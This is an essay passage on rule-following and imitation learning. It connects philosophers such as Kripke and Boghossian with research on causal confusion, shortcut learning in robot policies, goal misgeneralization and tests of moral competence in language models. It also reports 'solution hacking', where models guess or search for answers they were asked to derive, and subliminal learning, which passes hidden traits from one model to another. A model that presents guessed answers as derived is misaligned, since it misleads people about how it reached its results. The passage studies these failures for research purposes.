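Boghossian thinks that denying the first claim would be self-defeating, since he has been making inferences all along. He would prefer to deny the third, but the obvious replacement, that accepting a rule is having a disposition to conform to it, faces the familiar problems of mistakes and finitude. He also objects that the nurse's acceptance of her rule is supposed to explain why she is disposed to act as she does, and nothing can explain itself. This objection is weaker than he suggests, because a defender of the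 view can say that her acceptance explains her particular decisions and her training explains the disposition.

Boghossian argues that it also does not help to say that the nurse's brain makes the inference without her noticing. If a state of her brain represents the rule, some process must still work out what the rule requires. If no state represents it, the account is again an appeal to dispositions. Finally, he considers denying the fourth claim. A rule would then serve directly as someone's reason, without an inference, and following a rule would be a basic ability that philosophers cannot explain in other terms. He says it is not obvious that this makes sense. He also says Wright has moved towards similar ideas in *Rule-Following without Reasons* (2007). *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* instead defends the intention account against both Kripke's sceptic and this regress. Other philosophers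 deny that inference always involves following rules.

Denying the fourth claim fits what experienced nurses seem to do, which is to see the reading and act. But the account then explains very little about the process it was supposed to describe. Supporters of the view that the inner process decides have good examples of cases that don't count as rule-following, but they don't yet agree on what does.

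### A filter made of ranked reasons

Engineers might hope to avoid the problem by writing the reasons into the machine. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, a paper that shares its title with Markovits's. They give a reinforcement learning agent a filter that blocks any action for which the agent lacks sufficiently good moral reasons.

Their example is a grid with land to the north and south, water in between and a narrow bridge across it. The agent earns its reward by carrying a package from north to south as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. The filter uses two default rules, which are rules that hold unless a higher-ranked rule overrides them:

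person on the bridge → wait

person drowning → rescue

Now suppose that one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, in the agent's way. Both rules apply. The program checks whether any single move would satisfy both of them:

moves that count as waiting = {left, right, up, pull out, stay still}

moves that begin the rescue = {down}

No move is in both sets, so the agent can't obey both rules. If nobody has ranked the rules, the program picks one at random. If it picks waiting, the filter blocks "down", the agent chooses among the other five moves, and the person in the water may drown.

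A judge, who may be a human or another program, now tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. This correction gives a reason as well as the right action, while an ordinary demonstration shows only the action. The agent already has the rescue rule, so it only adds a ranking that puts rescuing above waiting. The next time the dilemma arises, the rescue rule overrides the waiting rule, and the filter allows only "down".

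That move pushes the bystander into the water. Baum and colleagues set aside what morality requires in such cases and ask only that the agent's choice be justifiable. Still, the ranking is crude, because the program registers that someone is on the bridge but not how many people are. They also assume that the agent is told which facts matter and which moves begin a rescue, and they leave evaluating the design to future work.

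In this design, the danger to the drowning person causes the rescue in the right sort of way. The danger triggers the rule, the rule limits the agent's moves, and anyone reading the program can see which rule made the difference. But the part of the agent that learns still has only the goal of delivering packages. That part is a bit like the driver of a lorry with a speed limiter. The lorry stays within the legal limit because the limiter is set to it, but nobody would praise the driver for that. Whether the agent acts for the reason therefore depends on whether the filter counts as part of the agent or as a restraint on it.

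Boghossian's regress doesn't stop the program from running. The program has to work out what its rules require, but it doesn't look up a further rule for doing so, because the computer's circuits carry out the steps. In Quine's terms, the circuits fit the rules of logic but aren't guided by them. The written rules therefore depend on a mechanism that has no written rules of its own, and the agent follows rules in the same sense as a calculator does. So writing down a rule doesn't explain what it is to follow one, though this isn't a defect in the engineering.

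A more practical regress remains, which Seo and Thorson (2022) describe in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*. They argue that applying any rule takes further rules, for instance to recognise the situations it covers, so that it is "rules all the way down". They recall the playwright Jean Kerr, who told her young sons before a dinner party not to use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. The boys ate the daisies on the table, which she hadn't thought to forbid.

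In triage, engineers could add the rule "low oxygen → urgent care" as a filter on the ambulance model. The rule would send the walk-in patient with a reading of 85 per cent to urgent care, but not the patient from the house fire, whose sensor reading is normal. The engineers could add another rule for patients who have been in a fire, but something would have to identify those patients from the notes taken at the door, and the obvious tool is a network trained on examples. That network might have learned to look for the word "smoke", which also appears in notes saying that a patient does not smoke.

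## Whether correct demonstrations reveal the reason behind them

The network that looks for the word "smoke" could have learned to do so from notes that nurses had sorted without mistakes. The ambulance model's 1,000 records contain no mistakes either. Whether correct records show why the nurse acted depends on which patients they include and on the learner's prior assumptions.

### An odds calculation

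Suppose an engineer is considering two explanations of the nurse's choices. Either the nurse sends patients to urgent care because their oxygen is low, or she sends them because they came by ambulance. From what the engineer knows about hospitals, the first explanation seems four times as likely as the second, so the odds start at 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, gives the new odds after each record:

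new odds = old odds × P(nurse's choice | oxygen) / P(nurse's choice | ambulance)

Low oxygen and arrival by ambulance always went together in the records, so both explanations give every recorded choice a probability of 1. Each record therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and they remain 4 to 1 after 10 records or 10,000. An engineer who had started at 1 to 4 would also have stayed there.

Then a patient with low oxygen walks in, and the nurse sends him to urgent care. The ambulance explanation gave this choice a probability of 0, so the choice rules it out. If the nurse makes a mistake one time in a hundred, whatever her rule is, the choice has a probability of 0.99 under the oxygen explanation and 0.01 under the ambulance explanation. The odds are then multiplied by 99, rising from 4:1 to 396:1. The earlier records still make no difference, because both explanations give each of those choices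 a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 divided by 0.99 is 1.

The 10,000 records do rule out many other explanations. For example, if some patients over 70 went to the waiting room, the nurse was not sending everyone over 70 to urgent care. But no number of records can separate two explanations that agree about every patient in them, which is also why the woman's past sums could not separate addition from quus. Even with the walk-in patient, another explanation remains possible. The nurse might send anyone to urgent care who has low oxygen *or* comes by ambulance, and only a patient with normal oxygen who arrives by ambulance, like the one with the broken wrist, would test that.

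A trained network may also learn less from the walk-in patient than the engineer does. On the original 1,000 records, the oxygen model and the ambulance model each have a total penalty of about 10.05. Adding him raises the oxygen model's penalty to about 10.06 and the ambulance model's to 14.66, so training now favours the oxygen model. But a network could also reduce its penalty by making an exception for 54-year-old men with his complaint and still using the ambulance for everyone else.

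### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings of an expert. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

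Unlike the triage records, these recordings may well contain the moments that separate the two explanations. Suppose the driver brakes for 50 frames of video, and the light is off in the first frame and on in the other 49. A network that brakes only when the light is on gets 49 frames right, so its penalty is low, but it is useless as a driver because it misses the frame in which the driver saw the pedestrian and reacted.

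The car is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also ran experiments with the same structure. They gave networks the expert's previous action as an extra input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. These networks needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without the extra input, or never caught up. In Pong, a network that could see the previous move predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than one that couldn't, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite earlier results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

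Researchers now call this causal confusion and have found several forms of it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on a common one, in which the learner sees a history of observations and repeats the expert's last action. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review the work since then and call the problem a standing hazard of imitation learning. They conclude that each form has so far needed its own remedy, unless the learner can repeatedly consult the expert, which takes a lot of resources.

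A rival explanation is that the mistakes come from feedback rather than confusion about causes, with the learner's own actions taking it into situations that the expert's recordings don't cover. This is plausible for the car, whose failure to brake keeps the light off. It cannot explain the ambulance model's mistake, because that model's decisions have no effect on how patients arrive.

### Robots that go by the camera angle

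Robots offer the clearest recent evidence, because engineers train many of them to imitate demonstrations that show each task in only one setting. The models that control them usually take camera images and a written instruction as input and produce movements as output. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models trained on a collection of more than a million demonstrations. When told to put a spoon on a towel in one simulated scene, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

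In a smaller experiment, Xing and colleagues trained a real robot arm on one instruction filmed from one camera position and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the robot carried out the first instruction. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time on such new pairings, and human raters scored its tendency to do the task associated with the camera position at 0.6. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. That score fell to 0, and the success rate rose to 75 per cent.

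This result is better than the odds calculation would suggest. The new demonstrations never showed the second instruction from the first camera position, so they fit both the rule "do what the instruction says" and the rule "do the third task when told to, and otherwise go by the camera". The first rule must have been easier for the robot to learn.

Xing and colleagues also have a formula for how closely the camera position and the task go together, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two collections of demonstrations that share no tasks and no camera positions, it is

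4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and positions within the two collections, measured in bits. If each collection has one task and one position, C is 0 and the score is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, each of the four quantities that make up C is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the score is one third. The camera position then shows which collection a demonstration belongs to, but not which of its four tasks to do, so the robot has to look at something else as well.

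More varied demonstrations can make a model perform worse if each variation appears with only one task. When the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own position, one model's success rate on new pairings of task and position dropped to zero.

Later models have the same problem. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot models that nearly always fetched a named object in a simulated scene. When they left the scene unchanged but named a different object, also visible and within reach, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, depending on the model, and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. Two of the models did much the same on real robots. The instruction had some influence, since replacing it with an unrelated sentence reduced success at the original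 task.

A model can use the words of an instruction as a shortcut, linking them to movements rather than to the objects they describe. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot model was trained on examples that paired the word "red" with downward movements. When the red object was at the top, the model still moved down. It scored 100 per cent on instructions about positions and 5 per cent on instructions that depended on what the objects were.

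A person can easily spot these mistakes and see that the camera's position was not why the demonstrators moved the arm as they did. But the data included the camera's position and not the demonstrators' reasons.

### The agent that followed the expert

A learner can also learn to follow the expert without learning the reason for the expert's actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated landscape that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner had gone.

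The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it received its recent rewards as input. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the paper that introduced the agent, reports that the agent repeated a wrong path even after the partner had left.

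The engineers trained this agent by reinforcement learning, not imitation, and rewarded it only for reaching the correct next sphere. Its rewards were therefore accurate, like the nurse's records. But the partner was never wrong in training, so following the partner earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order. A new nurse who copied a senior colleague would presumably stop once the patients began to collapse.

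Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. This one is stronger evidence because nobody designed it to fail.

### Any goal fits the behaviour

In the ambulance and oxygen example, one more patient was enough to identify the reason. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour is enough to determine what a person wants. This result directly challenges inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an expert's goals from what the expert does.

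They describe a person with a reward function R, which rates each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, with all the person's skill and biases. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then p(R) = π. An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R. But every R fits, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

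That planner is a cheat, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, reversing a person's goals costs almost nothing. Take the patient with low oxygen:

| | Reward for urgent care | Reward for the waiting room | Planner | Choice |
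|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse wants to help | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward | urgent care |
| The nurse wants to harm | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward | urgent care |

The second nurse wants patients to suffer but always chooses the action that least serves that goal. The program that describes her is only a couple of minus signs longer than the one that describes the first nurse, so a preference for simpler programs gives little basis for choosing between them.

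Other explanations assume that the nurse never makes a mistake. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does and has her pick the action with the highest reward. If she trusted the finger sensor and sent the patient from the house fire to the waiting room, then on this explanation that is what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this explanation is close to the simplest possible. They conjecture that the sensible one, in which she wants to help but the sensor misleads her, is more complicated because it has to describe her errors as well as her aims. The results also depend on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

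Their proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing cases with unusual patients cannot help. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, for example that nurses generally want their patients to live. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and mostly agree on them.

The theorem poses only a limited problem for imitation. An engineer who knew what the nurse would do with every possible patient would know whether a change in the oxygen reading alone would change her decision. A hospital that only wanted to copy her could do so without knowing whether she was kind. Her goals matter when the hospital wants a model that improves on her, because someone then has to identify her mistakes.

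### What learners bring with them

The engineer started with odds of 4 to 1, which did not come from the records. Someone who thinks that demonstrations can reveal reasons should say that learners already have some expectations before they see any demonstrations. If a learner already favours the right kind of explanation, a few demonstrations may be enough to reveal the reason.

Models differ in this respect. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues trained several robot models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own angle. When they swapped the angles, some models chose the task by the angle, but a small one called SmolVLA never did. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language with one from another model generally gave worse results. So what a model learns depends on its own biases as well as the data, but neither size nor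 general ability predicted which models would take the shortcut.

Human infants may have a much more useful one. In an experiment that the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published in 1988, 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a light by touching it with the forehead. A week later, two thirds of them did the same. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, repeated the experiment but varied whether the adult's hands were free. For some infants, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around her with both hands. For the others, the blanket lay over her shoulders, leaving her hands free. The head touch was copied by 75 per cent of the infants who saw her with free hands, but by only 27 per cent of those who saw her holding the blanket. The rest of that second group used their hands. More than half of the infants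 who did not copy her pointed at the adult, often smiling, which suggests that they remembered what she had done.

Gergely and colleagues explain this by supposing that infants expect adults to act sensibly. An adult with free hands would use her head only if doing so had some advantage, while an adult holding a blanket has to use her head either way. So only the first demonstration is evidence that using the head matters, and the infants seem to have treated it that way. If this is right, one-year-olds can infer the reason for an action using the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

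Later experiments have made it doubtful that the infants were doing this. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, got almost the same result in the two original conditions: 71 per cent of infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 29 per cent when they were occupied. But they suspected that the odd sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket had distracted the infants from the head touch. In a new condition, the adult wrapped herself up at the start and played with the infant for several minutes, so that the infant got used to the blanket. Her hands were just as occupied as before, yet 11 of 15 infants now copied the head touch. The reverse test, in which red smiley faces distracted infants from an adult with free hands, was less conclusive, because the drop in copying, to 8 of 15, could have been chance.

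Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2011. Infants have to put their hands on the table to lean forward, so they may copy the head touch more readily from an adult whose hands are also on the table. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports that infants copied most often when the adult's hands rested on the table, even if each hand was holding down a ball. The study also found no evidence of rational inference in its infants. But Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the results with the balls have other explanations, and posture cannot explain the behavior of the infants who got used to the blanket.

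The difference in results between free and occupied hands seems real, but it is weak evidence that infants grasp reasons. Like the engineer, the psychologists have several explanations that fit what the infants did in 2001, and repeating the original experiment would not have distinguished between them.

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten reported a clearer contrast in 2005. They showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to use a stick to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then into a hole at the front, where the reward was. The chimpanzees copied both steps when the box was opaque, but mostly left out the first when the box was transparent and they could see that the step was useless. The children copied both steps with either box.

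The chimpanzees seem to have used what they could see of the mechanism, while the children behaved as if an adult's action must have a point. Copying everything was less efficient with this box, but it is probably a good policy for a child learning table manners or spelling, where no mechanism shows what the right action is. What each group learned from the same demonstration depended heavily on the assumptions it started with.

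In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect in language models that they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then filtered out everything but the numbers, in which no human reader would have found a reference to owls, and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When they asked for its favourite animal, the student's answer was "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

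So demonstrations can pass on more about the demonstrator than anyone can see in them, but the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The effect depends on this shared starting point, which a nurse and a triage model lack, so it gives no reason to think that the model learns her reasons along with her decisions. It matters more for engineers who train one model on another's output, and they may pass on bad traits as easily as good ones.

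### Data that would settle the reason

The hospital needs records of patients who have one feature without the other. More records like the first 1,000 would not help, because those contain only two of the four possible combinations of oxygen and arrival. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so engineers cannot count on the right ones appearing by chance.

De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work from any subset of its inputs, which for the four entries in a triage record would mean 16 possible versions. They then asked the expert only about the situations in which the versions disagreed most. In the two control tasks, a small number of questions clearly improved performance, while a standard method of consulting the expert needed hundreds of questions in one task and tens of thousands in the other to do as well. The questions did not help in the Atari games. The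 researchers suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is not quite the same as scoring points. Trying out the versions and keeping the ones that scored best worked in all five tasks, but a hospital could hardly test versions on patients in this way.

A hospital could instead change one feature of the cases and hold the rest fixed. Such an intervention can reveal what watching cannot, because it breaks the link between that feature and whatever usually goes with it. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) discusses an experiment in which rats seemed sensitive to the difference between intervening and watching. The rats had learned that a light came before both a noise and some food. When they heard the noise, they searched for food, but less eagerly if they had caused the noise themselves by pressing a lever. *Initial State Interventions for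 Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that engineers can screen out some misleading inputs by varying the state in which a task begins, without asking the expert anything. For the nurse, the equivalent might be a training exercise with actors who have the same complaint and arrive in the same way, but whose monitors show different readings.

Engineers sometimes remove data instead. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. It had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally, and it succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. After the engineers found the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Removing an input can also work, as with the masked dashboard, but the engineers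 have to know which input is misleading. Deleting the ambulance entry from the triage records would discard evidence about who is very sick.

The engineers could ask the nurse what she would do with a walk-in patient whose oxygen is 85 per cent. Her answer would be one more demonstration, though a well-chosen one. Asking her which of two decisions is better doesn't help if both explanations favour the same decision. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which learners failed to identify the true goal even after many such comparisons. The engineers could also record where she looks, as *GABRIL* (2025) does with human players to steer a model towards the parts of the picture that matter. This would help to distinguish her from the colleague who never looked at the monitor, though a person can look at a number and then ignore it.

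Or the engineers could ask her why. She may be wrong about her own reasons, but they can check her answer against her decisions. If she says "low oxygen", sends the walk-in patient to urgent care and sends the patient with a broken wrist who came by ambulance to the waiting room, she is almost certainly going by oxygen and not by the ambulance. She might still be going by the number on the monitor and not by the danger it stands for. To find out, the engineers would have to show her the patient from the house fire.

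## Whether new cases expose a learner that lacks the reason

Engineers can test a model as they would test the nurse, with cases in which the expert's reason is present without the features that usually accompany it, or those features are present without the reason. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned openly available models on answers written by ChatGPT, hoping to get a comparable model cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a range of these imitators for an early test of this kind, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on targeted tests of knowledge and coding, the training had improved the imitators little or not at all, except on tasks that the examples covered well. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, which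 the raters mistook for ability.

Imitation looked much better once models had more to copy. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, most of them long worked solutions with false starts and checks left in. One of the smaller models then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest, compared with 47 per cent for the same starting model trained by reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that imitation can pass on ability as well as style. Dacheng Li and colleagues found in the same year that a model learned almost as well from worked solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones, but much less well when the steps were shuffled. Their result suggests that the model was mostly copying a way of working, but doesn't show whether it could then follow a rule.

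### Applying a rule to new numbers

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) start from Kripke's sceptical argument about rules. Even if a model does well on unfamiliar problems, it has answered only finitely many, and its answers fit different rules that diverge on later cases. They therefore test whether a model can state a general rule and follow it as the numbers change. These tests are also finite, so they don't answer the sceptic, but they can reveal failures in some models that ordinary tests miss.

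One test uses 214 pairs of school word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to give a formula for her income, which is (a − b − c) × d. In the second problem a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model gets its own formula back and has to apply it to these numbers:

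(347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485

Two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B, did about equally well when they simply solved the second problems, getting 91.6 and 90.2 per cent right. When they had to use their own formulas, they got 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. An ordinary test would not have shown that Qwen3-8B was much worse at writing a general formula and using it.

The researchers then made the numbers much larger, up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score with its own formulas fell to 43.5 per cent, although its formulas were about as good as before. Its score on solving the problems directly fell even further, to 36.4 per cent, so the problem was probably the long arithmetic, not the formulas.

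A second test gave models a written procedure for addition. The model adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes the resulting digit at the front of the answer so far, drops the last digit of each number, and repeats until no digits are left. It has to record every step and then state the sum. On five-digit numbers Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but in only 24 of those had it recorded the steps correctly. (An appendix to the paper seems to put the number of correct executions at zero, under looser scoring.)

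The model's work on 55,900 + 40,560 is typical. The partial answers should have been 0, 60, 460, 6460 and 96460. The model wrote 0, 00, 000, 0000 and 00000, but then gave the correct sum, 96,460. Across sums of all lengths, it recorded the right carry in 49.4 per cent of steps, about as often as if it had always written 0.

The model did not get those sums from the written steps, so it failed to follow the procedure in the prompt. It may still grasp addition, just as a shopkeeper who adds on an abacus and then fills in a worksheet carelessly can still add.

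Longer numbers are better evidence about addition itself. Someone who understands addition but slips at a steady rate per digit has as many chances to slip in one 35-digit sum as in seven five-digit sums. If she gets 90 per cent of five-digit sums right, she should get 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent. Barman and colleagues count its decline as evidence that models have not mastered applying a rule repeatedly, but ordinary slips could explain most of it. Such slips do not explain why Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to 0, since a steady rate would have predicted about 25 per cent.

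The most telling failures came from small models that the researchers had fine-tuned on examples of correct addition, the plainest form of imitation learning. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94 per cent of new sums right within that range but only 0.1 per cent right when the numbers had 16 or 17 digits. A steady rate of slips would not cause such a sharp drop. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, the model had matched its teacher up to a point but had no disposition to continue as the teacher would.

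Marking each digit's column helped with longer sums, whereas more examples of short sums probably would not have. Another small model, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got none of the sums right at 21 or 22 digits. The researchers then trained it with an extra input that marked each digit's column. The input contained nothing about carrying, but the model then got 73 per cent right at 21 or 22 digits and 34 per cent at 23 or 24.

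All of these are open models much weaker than the strongest available in 2026, and the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, in which the models work at length before answering. The results show that a model can score high without having a general rule, but they provide little evidence about whether the best models lack one.

### Right answers that nobody derived

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined stronger models on harder problems. They call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches a correct answer by guessing or searching instead of carrying out the step the problem was meant to test. In physics, for example, a model may recall a plausible formula and check that it fits the given data without deriving it. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer.

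The researchers asked experts with doctorates in mathematics, physics and chemistry to label 300 solutions, and used the labels to develop a panel of three language models. The panel then judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest and research-level problems. The share of correct answers it flagged as hacked ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. On easy textbook problems, it flagged only 2.2 per cent of solutions.

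Ren and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39 per cent of the hacks that experts had found. But it also flagged 17 per cent of the solutions that experts thought were clean. If both error rates held generally, a model that hacked 10 per cent of its solutions would have about 21 per cent of them flagged:

0.61 × 10 + 0.17 × 90 ≈ 21

The panel can't be that suspicious of everything, given its results on the easy problems. But the figures could well be too high for the models with the lowest rates.

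What counts as a hack is also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tests the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplies runs of primes until one gives the right product. The researchers classify this as a hack because the search replaces the number theory they expected. But every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. A mathematician with a computer might reasonably do the same. The model seems to have a sound reason for its answer, unlike one that recalls a formula without checking it.

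The more convincing evidence comes from forbidding shortcuts. The researchers told models to derive their answers or state that they could not. Under the strictest instructions, hacked solutions fell from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, and the models stated that they could not derive an answer on 22.5 per cent of problems. On the hardest problems, these statements mostly replaced the guesses, which suggests that the models had guessed because they could not derive the answers. On some contest problems, though, the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived rose, so there the models had been able to derive answers but had not done so.

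Shortcuts have also become rarer in most newer models. The rate fell across three successive versions of GPT and three of Gemini. It fell in Anthropic's Claude Opus models too, but rose again in the newest version tested.

### Moral judgement

Moral questions seldom have an agreed answer to check against. Models are also trained on an enormous amount of what people say about these questions, so an imitator should be good at agreeing with people about carefully prepared cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mostly check for this kind of agreement.

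In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Performance is hard to tell apart from competence because a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the "facsimile problem". Their notion of competence is close to what Arpaly requires for moral worth.

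One remedy is to write cases too strange for a model to have read about. UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the university where one of the paper's co-authors teaches, mentions an example about artificial insemination and a confusing family tree. Another remedy is to vary the details of a case. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer for the party but not for the day of the week. Varying the details would also expose the ambulance model.

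An older test varies how much effort the right action takes. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, begin with someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the volunteer stops turning up once the date is assigned to another site, the motive is fairly clear. The researchers built a simulated world in which a tall agent can pick fruit from trees and a short one can't. The tall agent can help by picking and dropping yellow fruit, the only kind the short agent can digest. The researchers then separated the yellow fruit from the red with an increasingly wide desert, so the tall agent had to go further out of its way to help.

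To count as acting more morally than another, an agent had to be less deterred by the burden of helping, while still being sensitive to burdens in morally neutral tasks. Without the second condition, an agent that was simply stubborn in every task would also qualify. Agents whose training had rewarded them partly for the other agent's success were less deterred by the desert, but the agents differed only on the first condition.

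The test would work well on Kant's merchant, since one could give him a chance to overcharge a child unnoticed. It works less well for identifying the right reason, because persistence is a better measure of how strong a motive is than of what the motive is. An agent with a fixed habit of dropping yellow fruit near short companions would keep doing it across any desert, while someone who helps for good reasons ought to stop at some point, such as when a third person needs the help more.

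### Picking out what matters

The nurse has to notice the oxygen reading among everything else in the record. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar skill in moral cases. Six language models and a group of lay people read 12 cases from published research and were asked, among other things, which features mattered morally. Several hundred raters compared the answers in pairs. Every model did at least as well as the lay people.

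The researchers then wrote 12 new cases, leaving in irrelevant details and taking out loaded words like "steal". Three of the six models now did worse than the lay people at identifying what mattered. The worst was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score implies that raters would prefer its answer to the lay person's about 41 per cent of the time. The new cases were also unpublished, whereas the models may have read the earlier ones before, so distraction by irrelevant details may not fully explain the worse results. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any question, which raises doubt about how much skill the raters could detect.

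Irrelevant material can also affect verdicts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added short, mildly emotional stories to moral dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar report that this shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

Newer models seem harder to distract, at least when they only have to list what matters. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 cases and added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. Eight recent models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions. A program then scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the highest possible score. Each model averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored about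 0.61. A much weaker model often scored no higher than that.

This is good evidence that the models don't lose the thread. It is weaker evidence that they never miss something important. Suppose a model lists ten features and the added noise makes it forget one. If the other nine still score 0.85 and the forgotten one scores 0.61 against its nearest match, the average falls only to about 0.83:

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.61 ≈ 0.83

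The score would hardly drop even if the omitted feature was the one that should have decided the case. The researchers also point out that a model could pass by producing the same generic list every time. Because the test measures lists and not verdicts, its results are compatible with those of Shaw and colleagues.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, defend models against another discouraging result. For *MoReBench* (2025), philosophers listed the points that a good discussion of each dilemma should cover, and the models' discussions covered too few of them. Zhu and Lazar object that writing a discussion is a different task from writing a checklist. When they asked three leading models to write checklists instead, the models' checklists included between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points.

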